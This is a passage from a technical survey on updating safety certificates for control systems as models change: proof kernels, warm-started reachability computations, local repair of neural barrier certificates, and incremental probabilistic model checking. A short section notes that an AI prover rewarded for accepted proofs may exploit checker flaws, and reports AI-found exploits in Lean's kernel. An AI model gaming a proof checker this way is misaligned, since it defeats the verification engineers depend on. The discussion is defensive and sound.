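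The search may also fail. In Kabra and colleagues' predator-and-prey example, one set of attempts spent its 12-dollar budget in 93 minutes without finding a proof, while the other found one in 28 minutes.

At design time, reusing proofs matters less for saving computation. If proving everything again costs a few dollars and takes an afternoon, saving half a second of solver time is unimportant. But people still have to read the statements, and dependency tracking reduces how much they have to reread. When Che and colleagues simulated 12,898 review decisions across 229 pairs of successive versions of Lean's mathematics library, their tool sent 118 back for another review. Every method that compared text either missed at least 38 of those 118 or sent back at least 13 times as many.

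### Why a small checker still matters

An AI prover can make mistakes, and if it gets a reward for every accepted proof, it may learn to exploit flaws in the checker. Proof assistants limit this risk with a kernel, a small program that checks every step of a proof, however the AI found it. *ProsaBuddy* (2026), in which AI agents prove that real-time software meets its deadlines, relies on this check, so misleading output from a tool the agents use during the search may waste time but cannot make the kernel accept an invalid proof.

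Proofs about physical systems often rely on more than a kernel. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) notes that KeYmaera X's automatic steps use the Wolfram Engine for arithmetic and differential equations. Kabra and colleagues print a proof script that passes its arithmetic to the solver Z3. When such a solver returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no counterexample exists, it gives the user nothing to inspect. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) found incorrect "unsatisfiable" results from Z3 and three other solvers.

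Philipp's remedy is to make Z3 write a certificate for each "unsatisfiable" answer and to accept the answer only if a small verified checker approves the certificate. This worked for all 3,726 queries from 20 software packages. The queries came from verifying Rust programs, so the method still needs testing on the arithmetic of braking distances.

Even small proof checkers have flaws. The September release notes for Lean (2026) describe three ways to make it accept a proof of a false statement, all found with OpenAI's internal models and since fixed. Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted one of the false proofs. The July notes for Lean (2026) describe another flaw in Lean's kernel. Nanoda did not share it, but a single proof could exploit both that flaw and a separate one in nanoda. The September flaws required deliberately constructed input, which an engineer is unlikely to write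 by accident but an AI might find. Engineers who accept certificates from an AI should therefore run at least two independent checkers and keep them up to date.

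## Updating safe sets and barrier certificates from the old solution

A numerical certificate is either a neural network or a table of values on a grid, so engineers have no proof script to edit. Recomputing it from scratch after a revision can take hours. Engineers can save time with a warm start, which begins the new computation from the old solution, or with a local repair, which changes the certificate only near where the world has changed.

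### How a solver computes a safe set

The certificate here is the safety value V from Fisac and colleagues' method. For each state, V is the margin that the controller can guarantee to keep from the constraints when it starts there. For the cart, the margin is its distance from the wall.

A solver finds V by looking further and further ahead. It lays a grid over the possible states and first gives each grid point x its present margin, l(x). In each round, it then replaces the value at every point with

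V_new(x) = min{l(x), max_u min_d V_old(x′)},

where x′ is the state one short time step later, u is the controller's action and d is the disturbance. Wang and colleagues give the same rule without the disturbance. After k rounds, V is the smallest margin over the next k steps. Once the values stop changing, they hold for all future time, and the points with V ≥ 0 form the safe set.

Suppose the cart is 11 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, its brakes deliver 4 m/s², and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. The cart's value starts at 11. Each round subtracts the distance the cart covers in one more step of full braking. The value falls below zero in round 17 and settles at −1.5 in round 25, because the cart needs 12.5 metres to stop.

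The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at six variables for systems without special structure. They used about 159 million points for a car model with five variables. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps, so halving the spacing with five variables multiplies the work by 64.

### What a warm start guarantees

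A warm start begins from the old V instead of l(x). Suppose a revision lowers the cart's braking rate from 5 to 4 m/s². The old value at 11 metres and 10 m/s is 1. With a warm start, this value falls below zero in round 6 instead of round 17, and comes within half a metre of the correct value in round 14 instead of round 20. It still takes 25 rounds to settle completely, so the number of rounds saved depends on the precision the engineers need.

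*Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) proved that the final result is never too optimistic, whatever the starting function, and that it is exact if the starting function is nowhere below the true new V.

Both proofs use the fact that the update rule preserves order, meaning that if one function is nowhere above another, this remains true after both are updated. The rule also lowers the starting function to l(x) wherever it was higher. From then on, the warm-started values cannot exceed those of an ordinary computation after the same number of rounds, so they cannot settle above the true V. The proof of exactness also uses the fact that updating the true V leaves it unchanged. Values that start at or above V therefore stay at or above it, and since they cannot settle above it, they settle on V.

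When a revision makes safety harder to maintain, for example because of weaker brakes, stronger wind or a new obstacle, the old V is at least as high as the new one everywhere, and a warm start gives the exact result. When a revision makes safety easier to maintain, the result may be too cautious. In an extreme case, the starting function is −1 everywhere. Each round uses the best available next value, which is at most −1, so the function never rises and no state counts as safe.

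The values are less trustworthy while the computation is still running. In round 5, the cart's value is still 0.1, although the cart can no longer stop in time. Tonkens, Kojima and colleagues point out in *Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly* (2026) that a positive value at this stage guarantees safety only for the time the rounds have covered, which here is half a second. If the new data instead show that the system is easier to keep safe than the old model assumed, the old function is still a valid certificate, and so is every function the solver produces on the way to the new one.

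*Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) had made the stronger claim that each round keeps a safe function safe and makes an unsafe one less unsafe. Tonkens and colleagues qualify this, because the ordinary update can also add unsafe states to the set along the way. They instead let the values only fall until the remaining set is safe, and then let the set grow again. Even so, the system may already be in a state that the revision has made unsafe, like the cart at 11 metres.

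### How much time a warm start saves

In 2021, Herbert and colleagues used warm starts for the simulated quadcopter that had to wait in a smaller safe set after the wind changed. The quadcopter has ten state variables, so a full grid with 50 points per variable would have about 10¹⁷ points. At their estimate of a millisecond per point, computing over that grid would take about three million years.

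The model is first split into parts that do not affect one another. Near hover, motion along each horizontal axis depends on four variables, and vertical motion depends on two. This leaves two grids of about six million points each and one of 10,000. The split gives exact results only because the model ignores the coupling that larger tilts would cause between the parts.

Computing all three parts from scratch for a new wind estimate took 11,288 seconds on a 2015 laptop. A warm start cut this to 1,327 seconds. Solving on a coarse grid first and using the result as the starting function for the fine grid cut it further to 123 seconds. The same theorem covers this step because it allows any starting function. In live simulation, where the computer was also running other tasks, updates took 206.6 seconds on average.

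Much of the gain came from the coarse grid. Computing the initial safe set with a coarse first grid, but no old solution to reuse, took 291 seconds. The update, which started from the old solution, was only about 2.4 times faster, although the two computations used different wind estimates.

A smaller revision also leaves less to recompute. For the quadcopter that moved only up and down, the update after the wind changed took 0.71 seconds, compared with 2.43 seconds from scratch. When the wind had not changed and the new data only adjusted the estimate slightly, a warm-started update took 0.13 seconds, compared with 2.60 seconds from scratch.

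### Faster solvers and smaller updates

Recomputing from scratch has since become much faster for small models. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver that runs on graphics processors and handles up to four variables. On a workstation, it solved a three-variable problem in 9 milliseconds. A four-variable problem took 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points per variable and 0.22 seconds with 51. The quadcopter's four-variable parts had grids of similar size and took more than 5,500 seconds each. The comparison is rough because the dynamics and time horizons differ, but engineers with a model this small may no longer need a warm start.

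Computation time still grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each further variable also had 51 grid points, a fifth would raise the 0.22 seconds to at least 11 seconds and a sixth to almost 10 minutes. For larger systems, Wang and colleagues recommend learned certificates. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), for instance, describes functions trained to estimate V directly from the robot's current observations. These functions need no new grid computation when the surroundings change, but they only approximate V.

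Grid solutions are approximations too, so engineers need a margin around a computed safe set. On the four-variable problem, the set of unsafe states that Weekly and Bayen computed was at first about 7 per cent smaller than the one from an established solver. The two programs treated the edge of the grid differently and smoothed the values by different amounts. When both settings were matched, the difference fell to 0.6 per cent or less.

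Another way to save time is to update only part of the grid. Tonkens and colleagues' HJ-Patch starts with the grid points near the boundary of the old safe set. After each round, it drops the points whose values did not fall and adds the neighbours of those whose values did. It stops when no points are left. A new obstacle affects only a short stretch of the boundary, so few points need updating. However, HJ-Patch can only shrink the safe set, so it cannot add states that new data show to be safe.

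Tonkens and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a wheeled robot that discovered obstacles as it drove. Recomputing from scratch was too slow, and the robot crashed. A warm start over the whole grid needed a graphics processor to keep up. HJ-Patch ran on an ordinary processor and avoided a collision in nine of ten runs. Logs from the tenth show delays in sending the updated function to the safety filter, which may explain the crash. The robot's model has four variables, so a solver as fast as Weekly and Bayen's might now recompute from scratch fast enough. They have not yet tested their solver as a safety filter on a robot whose disturbances change during a mission.

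When the wind gets stronger or the motors weaker, HJ-Patch has to recheck the entire boundary and loses much of its advantage. Engineers can prepare for such changes instead. *From Space to Time* (2025) describes a system that stores safety filters for several disturbance bounds and switches to the one with the smallest bound above the measured disturbance. This requires no computation after the change, but it works only up to the largest stored bound.

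### Repairing a barrier certificate inside a box

Lv and colleagues repair neural barrier certificates after a new obstacle appears. They draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old policy and the old barrier B outside it. Inside the box, they look for a local barrier B_new and, if necessary, a local policy. B_new must satisfy the usual barrier conditions, where the initial states are those at which the system can enter the box.

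The first attempt changes only the last layer of the network. The earlier layers compute features from the state, and the last layer outputs a weighted sum of them. Lv and colleagues keep the features, shift and stretch the new box to fit a region that an earlier certificate covered, and look for new weights. With the features, the policy and the dynamics fixed, each barrier condition at a grid point is a linear inequality in the weights, so a linear programme can find the weights with the smallest total violation. If the total violation is zero, B_new is valid throughout the box, because the inequalities include margins for the states between grid points.

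The cart's barrier for b = 5, B = 0.1v² − d, is also a weighted sum of features, with weights 0.1, −1 and 0 on v², d and 1. If a crate appears three metres in front of the wall, changing the last weight to 3 gives B = 0.1v² − d + 3, which is zero for a cart stopped at the crate and positive beyond it. This repair works if the policy already brakes in time for the crate, but no choice of weights helps if the policy brakes only for the wall.

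In that case, the second attempt also changes the policy. The violation that the linear programme could not remove measures how far the current policy is from one that can have a certificate. The method adjusts the policy network to reduce this violation and solves the linear programme again after each adjustment. If time runs out, the third attempt trains a new policy and barrier from scratch, but only for the box.

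### Joining the pieces into one proof

A valid barrier inside the box and another outside do not yet prove that the whole system is safe, because the system can cross from one region to the other. Lv and colleagues multiply B_new by a positive constant α and extend the step condition to these crossings. With λ and λ′ as the constants in the step conditions for B and B_new, they require that:

- on the way in, the largest value of αB_new just after entry is at most λ times the smallest value of B just before entry;
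- on the way out, the largest value of B just after exit is at most αλ′ times the smallest value of B_new just before exit.

These conditions use the worst case on each side, so a safe repair can fail them. Suppose λ and λ′ are both 0.9, B lies between −0.5 and −0.2 just before entry, and B_new lies between −0.4 and −0.3 everywhere near the edge of the box. The entry condition then requires αB_new to be at most −0.45, so α must be at least 1.5. With α = 1.5, the exit condition requires B to be at most −0.54 wherever the system leaves the box. A larger α would make the exit condition stricter.

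For safety alone, it is enough that B_new is at most zero at every entry to the box and B is at most zero at every exit. The step condition then keeps B_new at or below zero while the system is in the box, which keeps the system away from the obstacle. B is at most zero when the system leaves, so the old proof applies again. A repair that fails Lv and colleagues' boundary test may therefore still pass this simpler one.

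When more obstacles appear, each gets its own box, and the system must not be able to jump directly from one box to another. The proof for this case assumes that the boundary checks of earlier boxes still hold. This assumption seems to need a further check, because a detour around the second obstacle could lead the system into the first box at a point it could not reach before.

### How well the repairs worked

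Lv and colleagues added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four simulated systems: two small benchmark systems called B1 and B2, a car that has to climb a hill, and a pendulum. The repair succeeded in all 20 cases. The times below include the boundary check.

| System | Full retraining, first obstacle (s) | Repair, first obstacle (s) | Repair, second obstacle (s) | Repair, later obstacles (s) |
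|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 | 68 | 14 | 14–15 |
| B2 | 1,310 | 50 | 54 | 11 |
| Hill-climbing car | 1,114 | 322 | 29 | 28–29 |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 | 83 | 84–86 |

Full retraining produced no verified result within two hours for the pendulum or for any obstacle after the first. Retraining succeeded in only three cases, where repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times faster, for an average of 17.3. The retraining started from scratch, and continuing to train the old networks might have been a stronger baseline.

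The first repair was usually the hardest. Changing the last layer was never enough for the first obstacle, where the car and the pendulum needed local retraining, but it was always enough from the third obstacle on. This seems to be because each repair started from the previous local barrier, which already encoded how to avoid one obstacle in a box. When Lv and colleagues started every repair from the original barrier instead, the first two attempts failed for all five obstacles on both the car and the pendulum.

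Working in a small region and reusing the old network both saved time. For the first obstacle on B1, training from scratch in the small region took 222 seconds, about a seventh of the time for full retraining. Reusing the old network reduced this to 66 seconds. For the second obstacle, training from scratch in the region took 195 seconds, and reusing the old network took 10.

After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16.2 per cent less reward on average than the original policy. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, since a system that has to go around obstacles cannot always take the best route.

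### Choosing the size of the box

The box must be large enough to give the system room to avoid the obstacle. Outside the box, the cart still follows its old policy and may approach the crate at 10 m/s. With b = 5, it needs 10 metres to stop. If the box begins only 6 metres before the crate, no local policy can prevent a collision.

By default, the box extends beyond the obstacle on each side by twice the obstacle's width. Lv and colleagues varied this extension for the third obstacle:

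| Extension relative to default | B1 | B2 | Hill-climbing car | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | failed | failed | failed | failed |
| 0.8 | failed | failed | last layer, 8 s | last layer, 11 s |
| 1.0 | last layer, 11 s | last layer, 9 s | last layer, 12 s | last layer, 15 s |
| 1.2 | last layer, 17 s | last layer, 13 s | policy too, 95 s | policy too, 160 s |
| 1.4 | policy too, 92 s | policy too, 95 s | retraining, 403 s | retraining, 863 s |

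The retraining times don't include earlier failed attempts. A larger box has more grid points, and one set of weights has to satisfy the conditions at all of them. Lv and colleagues suggest starting with a small box and enlarging it if the repair fails. For a vehicle, engineers could use the stopping distance to rule out boxes that are certainly too small.

### Repair compared with shielding

A shield, a kind of safety filter, needs no repair but has to check the system's actions on every run. Lv and colleagues compared the total computing time of repair and shielding over 200 runs. With three obstacles on B1, repair took 96 seconds and shielding took 573. On the pendulum, repair took 1,102 seconds and shielding took 1,841. Repaired systems succeeded in every run and earned more reward. Shielded systems succeeded in 97 per cent of runs on B1 and 99 per cent on B2 with three obstacles, and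 in all runs in the other cases.

Whether repair or shielding takes less time overall depends on how long the obstacle stays. With one obstacle, the shield took about 1.3 seconds per run on B1 and 7 on the pendulum, so repair made up for its initial computing time after about 50 and 133 runs, respectively. Shielding takes less time if the obstacle disappears sooner. Lv and colleagues recommend repair for lasting changes in places such as mines, where machines repeat the same routes, but do not claim that it is better in general.

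Shielding can also start immediately, whereas Lv and colleagues' repair took between 11 seconds and more than 15 minutes. They do not say what the system does during that time. It would have to stop, hand over to a fallback controller, or rely on a shield until the repair is ready.

### Changes that do not fit in a box

In their experiments, Lv and colleagues change only the set of unsafe states and assume that the dynamics are known and fixed. They do not address inaccurate models or noisy measurements, except to suggest larger unsafe sets or wider margins when the size of the error is known. If the cart's brakes weaken, the step condition changes at every state where the cart is moving. The box would have to cover all these states, and little of the old certificate would remain.

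Lv and colleagues' method might still work when the dynamics change in only one place, such as a patch of ice on the cart's track. The box would have to cover the ice and the stretch before it where the cart needs to slow down. The step condition in the linear programme already contains the dynamics, so engineers could insert the revised braking rate for the ice and keep the old one elsewhere. Lv and colleagues did not test this, and engineers would need a reliable estimate of where the ice ends.

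## Rechecking probabilistic models as their estimates change

A world model with probabilities estimated from data changes slightly with almost every new batch, whereas new obstacles appear only occasionally. Such models are usually Markov chains or Markov decision processes. In a Markov chain, a system moves between a finite number of states, and the probability of each move depends only on the current state. A Markov decision process also offers a choice of actions in each state, and it becomes a Markov chain once a policy specifies which action to take. The certificate proves that the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is below a limit. Programs called probabilistic model checkers compute this probability.

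Suppose a drone has to land on a platform. Each attempt succeeds with probability a and ends in a crash with probability c. Otherwise the drone climbs away and tries again. Let r be the probability that it eventually crashes. It either crashes on the first attempt or has to repeat the attempt and faces the same risk again, so r = c + (1 − a − c)r, which gives

r = c/(a + c).

With a = 0.90 and c = 0.001, the risk is 0.0011, which is under a limit of 0.002. If new data change the estimates to a = 0.70 and c = 0.0015, the risk rises to 0.0021 and the certificate no longer holds. Either change alone would have kept the risk under the limit, at 0.0014 with the lower a and 0.0017 with the higher c. Engineers therefore have to recheck the model as a whole instead of comparing each estimate with its own limit.

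### Computing a formula once

Once engineers have the formula c/(a + c), a recheck takes one addition and one division. *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli, 2011) proposed a way to bring model checking to running systems, and a longer paper, *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time* (Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi), gives the full method. At design time, a program derives a formula for the whole Markov chain, leaving the uncertain probabilities as symbols. After each revision, the system only inserts the new values.

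The derivation uses a matrix Q, which contains the probabilities of moving between the states that the system eventually leaves for good, and a matrix R, which contains the probabilities of moving from those states to a final one. The sum I + Q + Q² + …, which equals (I − Q)⁻¹, gives the average number of visits to each state that the system eventually leaves. Multiplying this sum by R gives the probability of ending in each final state. For the drone, Q is the single number 1 − a − c, so the average number of attempts is 1/(a + c). Multiplying this by c gives the risk, c/(a + c).

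Filieri and colleagues applied the method to a wireless sensor that must keep its radio on until it has synchronised with its network. The formula gives the expected radio time from the period between communication rounds and the probability that a message arrives. With a period of 5.6 seconds, the radio time is 9.9 seconds if 80 per cent of messages arrive, just under the limit of 10. If only 60 per cent arrive, the radio time rises to 24 seconds. Solving the formula for the period shows that shortening it to 2.5 seconds would meet the limit again. The sensor has an 8 MHz processor and very little memory, but it can evaluate the formula in less than a millisecond.

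On random chains with 50 to 500 states, the evaluation time stayed almost constant. Two conventional model checkers took orders of magnitude longer, and their times grew quickly with model size.

Deriving the formula is the slowest step. For chains with 100 states and up to 45 uncertain probabilities, it never took more than five minutes, but in the worst case the length of the formula grows faster than any power of the number of states. The method therefore suits models in which only a few probabilities are uncertain. *Fast Parametric Model Checking with Applications to Software Performability Analysis* (Fang, Calinescu and colleagues, 2023) speeds up the derivation by splitting the chain into fragments. Rounding errors can also accumulate in long formulas, so the check needs a margin for them when a system is close to its limit.

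Engineers can also use a formula to see which estimates affect the risk most. At the drone's original estimates, raising c by 0.0001 adds about 900 times as much risk as lowering a by the same amount. Measuring c more precisely would therefore make the bound more reliable, although a may still matter if it changes by much more than c, as it does in the example.

The formula holds for one policy and the outcomes engineers foresaw. If the drone can also land safely but then slide off the platform, they need a new formula.

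### Rechecking only the affected components

When engineers cannot foresee which probabilities will change, they can rerun the model checker on part of the model. In *Incremental Quantitative Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu divide the model into strongly connected components, which are groups of states that can all reach one another. Once the system leaves a component, it cannot return.

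The risk in a state depends only on what can happen from that state on. A change in one component can therefore affect the risk in that component and in earlier ones, but not in later ones. Suppose the drone's mission consists of take-off, delivery, landing and shutdown, each with its own component. New landing probabilities require a recheck of landing, delivery and take-off, but not of shutdown. If the recheck of landing shows that the risk at its start is unchanged, the earlier components don't need a recheck either.

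The method computes the highest risk that any policy could cause. If this risk is below the limit, the certificate also remains valid after the policy is retrained.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues changed the probabilities at three randomly chosen states in models of network protocols and of a consensus algorithm. The times below leave out the search for components, which the program does not have to repeat.

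| Model | States | Full recheck (s) | Incremental recheck (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning network addresses | 2,288,771 | 191 | 24.2 |
| Wireless network | 1,295,218 | 16.4 | 0.9 |
| Consensus, three processes | 729,337 | 10.5 | 0.2 |
| Consensus, two processes | 24,678 | 5.3 | 0.03 |
| Consensus, two processes, larger | 32,486 | 11.1 | 11.2 |

The saving depends on where the changes are. There was no saving in the last row, probably because almost every component came before a changed one. A system that must finish its recheck by a deadline therefore cannot rely on the average saving.

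To save more time, the program can keep a component's old values if the values in the components after it have changed by less than some tolerance. For one revision, the error is also below the tolerance. Over many revisions the errors can add up, as in the slack test, so engineers should compare the later components' new values with the ones used when the component was last fully computed.

The numerical method can also underestimate the risk. Value iteration starts with a risk of zero in every state except the unsafe ones and raises the values round by round. Many programs stop when a round changes every value by less than a threshold. Suppose a hovering drone lands with probability 0.0009 each second and crashes with probability 0.000002. Its true risk of crashing before it lands is 0.0022, but the first round raises the value only to 0.000002. With a threshold of 0.00001, the program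 stops there and reports almost no risk. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) describes a safer approach, which also computes upper bounds and stops only when the upper and lower bounds are close together.

The incremental method requires the possible moves to stay the same, so no probability may change to or from zero. In later work, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues also reuse earlier results when they rebuild the model after a running system changes.

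### Checking the worst case in advance

An interval model gives each probability a range instead of a single value. Suppose engineers had allowed a to range from 0.70 to 0.95 and c from 0.0005 to 0.0015. The risk is highest, at 0.0021, when a is lowest and c is highest. The engineers would have known before deployment that the drone's risk could exceed its limit even if both probabilities stayed within the ranges they considered plausible.

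The engineers could then have certified a smaller range, with a at least 0.75 and c at most 0.0015. The risk in this range is at most 0.001996, just under the limit. The certificate stays valid for every estimate within the range, by the inclusion argument for model families. A revision to a = 0.70 falls outside it, so the engineers would know immediately that they had to recheck.

In larger models, the checker uses a robust form of value iteration. For each state and action, it gives the successors with the highest risk as much probability as the intervals allow, while keeping the total at 1. It then chooses the action with the lowest worst-case risk and repeats the calculation until the values settle. This produces a policy and a bound on its risk.

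How much data this takes depends on the type of interval. Suppose tests show one crash per 1,000 attempts, and engineers want a 99 per cent interval for c with an upper limit of 0.0015. Hoeffding's inequality, a common formula that ignores how rare the event is, requires about 10.6 million attempts. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of crashes, requires about 38,000. Those attempts would still include 38 crashes, so most of the data would have to come from a simulator.

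*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that updates an interval model during data collection. The method starts with very wide intervals, then repeatedly computes a robust policy and its worst-case performance, gathers more data and updates the intervals. Users can stop it at any time and use the latest policy.

They tried Hoeffding intervals and a more flexible type that can also widen or move when new data contradict it. Each flexible interval has a strength, which is the number of earlier samples it counts for. If the old lower bound is P, its strength is n, and k of N new attempts succeed, then the new lower bound is

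(nP + k)/(n + N).

The method keeps a low and a high value for the strength n, and uses the low one if the data conflict with the old intervals. Suppose the lower bound on a is 0.85, with n between 50 and 100, and 70 of 100 new attempts succeed. The observed rate of 0.70 is below the old bound, so the method uses n = 50 and lowers the bound to 0.75. With n = 100, the bound would have fallen only to 0.775.

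The new bound of 0.75 is still above the observed rate. If the true rate is 0.70 and c is 0.0015, the drone's risk is 0.0021, but a check that uses 0.75 as the lowest possible value of a would pass. The flexible intervals come close to the true probabilities as data accumulate, but they don't limit the chance of a false certificate before then. In most of Suilen and colleagues' simulations, policies performed at least as well as the interval models predicted. Models with a single estimate for each probability overstated performance more often than the interval models did.

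### Using causes that several probabilities share

Interval models usually treat every probability as independent, which makes their worst cases too pessimistic. Suppose a drone's success rate is θ on one platform and 0.9θ on another, where θ is the unknown reliability of its landing sensor. Data from the second platform alone put the success rate there between 0.70 and 0.85. Data from the first platform put θ between 0.88 and 0.92, which narrows the interval for the second to between 0.792 and 0.828.

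Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, turn the intervals into constraints on the shared parameters and then calculate the range of values each probability can still take. In their largest model of a Mars rover with unreliable communication links, ordinary intervals from 100,000 simulated runs showed only that a policy's probability of success was between 0 and 0.877. Using the shared parameters narrowed this range to between 0.599 and 0.635 with the same data, and increased computation time from 2,169 to 2,306 seconds. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) also reports that robust policies need much less data when the method uses the model's structure.

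Sometimes no parameter values satisfy all the constraints. If the second platform's success rate were between 0.60 and 0.70, θ could be at most 0.78, which would contradict the first platform's data. If the assumed relationship is correct, the probability of such a contradiction is at most the error probability chosen for the intervals, so a contradiction is evidence that the relationship is wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues then return to the ordinary intervals, which do not rely on that assumption.

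### An error budget for many revisions

A 95 per cent confidence interval has up to a 5 per cent chance of missing the true value. If engineers compute a new interval from independent data at each of 20 revisions, the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). A certificate based on a wrong interval may stay in force until the next revision.

An error budget limits this probability to a total d over all revisions. The probability that at least one error occurs is never more than the sum of the individual error probabilities, even if the errors are related. Engineers can therefore give each revision a share of d, as long as the shares add up to no more than d. Since they don't know how many revisions there will be, they need an endless series of shares. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the shares add up to exactly d if revision k gets

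δₖ = 6d/(π²k²).

Later shares are smaller, so they require wider intervals. With n samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of ±√(ln(2/δₖ)/(2n)), where δₖ is the kth share. For d = 0.01, the first share is 0.0061 and the tenth is 0.000061. The logarithms are 5.80 and 10.40, so at equal sample size the tenth interval is √(10.40/5.80) = 1.34 times as wide as the first.

| Revision | Share of error probability | Width relative to the first interval |
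|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0061 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.0015 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0.00024 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.000061 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 0.00000061 | 1.61 |

The tenth interval needs 79 per cent more samples than the first to be equally narrow. If the drone keeps its old data, it will usually have far more samples than that by then.

Halving the share at each revision also keeps the total within d, but the shares shrink too quickly. Kueffner and colleagues prove that with such a budget and a constant number of new samples per revision, the widths of the intervals do not converge to zero. With 1,000 new landings per revision, Hoeffding intervals would stay wider than about ±0.019 however many landings the drone made.

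Each revision's share of the error probability also has to be divided among all the uncertain probabilities in the model. With 1,000 of them, each gets a thousandth of the share, which makes the tenth revision's intervals about 29 per cent wider than for a single probability. Suilen and colleagues' printed formula for Hoeffding intervals seems to contain a mistake, because it divides the width of the interval by the number of probabilities instead of dividing the error probability. With 1,000 probabilities, this would make the intervals a thousand times narrower than for a single one, when they should be wider.

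### Stopping when the results look good

This budget assumes that engineers choose the sample size for each revision in advance. In practice, they may keep testing until the drone passes. Suppose its true risk is exactly 0.002, and they calculate a new 99 per cent interval after every landing, stopping as soon as one lies entirely below 0.002. If the interval's width after n landings shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, random fluctuations will eventually produce such an interval with probability 1. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem about how far averages stray from their true value. The final interval then excludes the true risk, even though the same formula would have included it 99 per cent of the time at any sample size chosen in advance.

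Kueffner and colleagues found this error in the correctness proofs of six earlier papers, including the one by Suilen and colleagues. They could not find a case where the programs based on Hoeffding intervals reliably failed, because those intervals are so wide. The flaw becomes more serious when engineers switch to narrower intervals to get by with less data.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each sample, with a high probability that all of them contain the true value at once. Engineers can therefore check the results as often as they like and stop sampling at any time without invalidating this guarantee.

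One way to construct such a sequence is to bet against each possible value, much as Cao and colleagues' monitor bets against a barrier certificate. Suppose someone wants to test whether a is 0.90 and predicts 0.70 from earlier landings. The score starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.70/0.90, or 0.78, and each failure by 0.30/0.10, or 3. If a is 0.90, the average factor is 0.90 × 0.78 + 0.10 × 3 = 1, so, as with the monitor, the score has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching 100. If a is 0.70, the score typically reaches 100 after about 30 landings, which rules out 0.90. The confidence sequence contains every value the data have not yet ruled out.

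Kueffner and colleagues also developed a test that bounds the risk in each state directly, without first bounding every probability. They compared 20 methods on standard models by how many samples each needed to reach a given precision. On average, the new test needed 1.3 times as many samples as the best method for each model, while the only earlier method they considered sound needed 50 times as many. The code for the earlier method divided the error probability incorrectly, so they rewrote it for the comparison.

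With confidence sequences, engineers divide the error budget once among the states and actions, and don't have to divide it further among revisions. The resulting guarantee covers all later revisions as long as the true probabilities stay the same.

### Data collected by the policy itself

Even a large data set can give the wrong probabilities if the policy decided when to collect the data. Suppose the wind at the platform is calm half the time and gusty the other half. In calm wind, a is 0.90 and c is 0.001. In gusts, a is 0.50 and c is 0.002. The original policy waits for calm wind, so its data give a risk of 0.0011. A retrained policy saves time by landing in any wind. Its averages are a = 0.70 and c = 0.0015, which give a risk of 0.0021. This is above the limit, although the world has not changed. More data from the original policy would not have revealed the higher risk, because that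 policy never tried to land in gusts.

The model was wrong because it left out the wind, which the policy used to decide. If wind is part of the state, the data for each combination of state and action are unbiased, whichever policy collected them. There are no data for landings in gusts, so their probability interval runs from 0 to 1, and the worst-case check fails until someone provides evidence that such landings are safe.

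Collecting that evidence may be dangerous. Suilen and colleagues explore with an optimistic policy, which acts as if the most favourable probabilities in the intervals were true. Kueffner and colleagues use a similar rule and note that their method deliberately explores unsafe states. Both methods are therefore better suited to a simulator or a protected test site than to a drone in service.

A policy can also bias an average by giving up on an action after bad luck. Suppose it tries a new platform once, and again only if the first landing succeeds. If the true success rate is 0.90, the first landing fails in 10 per cent of cases and leaves an estimate of 0. Both landings succeed in 81 per cent of cases, and the first succeeds and the second fails in 9 per cent. The average estimate is therefore 0.81 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.855, which is below the true rate. A policy that stops collecting data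 after good luck biases the estimate upward instead. Confidence sequences remain valid in both cases because their guarantee holds at any stopping point.

### Old data after the world has changed

Engineers can combine old and new data only if both describe the same probabilities. Suppose the drone makes 9,000 landing attempts with a success rate of 0.90, then its sensor degrades and it makes 1,000 more with a success rate of 0.70. The combined rate is 0.88, with a 99 per cent Hoeffding interval from 0.864 to 0.896, which contains neither the old rate nor the new one. Confidence sequences have the same weakness, and Kueffner and colleagues leave changing probabilities to future work.

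Suilen and colleagues deal with change by capping the strength of the old interval. If its lower bound is 0.90 with a strength of 10,000, then 100 new attempts with 70 successes lower the bound only to 0.898. With a cap of 100, the same attempts lower it to 0.80. In one experiment, they swapped the probabilities of a simulated system after 100 to 100,000 runs. Only the flexible intervals found the best policy both before and after the swap, and they adapted faster with a lower cap. The researchers left out Hoeffding intervals because their guarantee no longer applies once the probabilities change.

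If engineers know how fast a probability can drift, they can get a guarantee by using only recent data. Suppose a changes by at most 0.0001 per attempt. The average over the last n attempts can then differ from the current value by up to about 0.0001 × n/2, in addition to the statistical error. A longer window reduces the statistical error but increases the error from drift. At 99 per cent confidence with Hoeffding's inequality, a window of about 640 attempts gives the narrowest interval, ±0.096. Further landings don't narrow it, because older data go out of date as new data arrive. An interval this wide might be useful for a but not for c, where the difference between 0.001 and 0.0015 matters.

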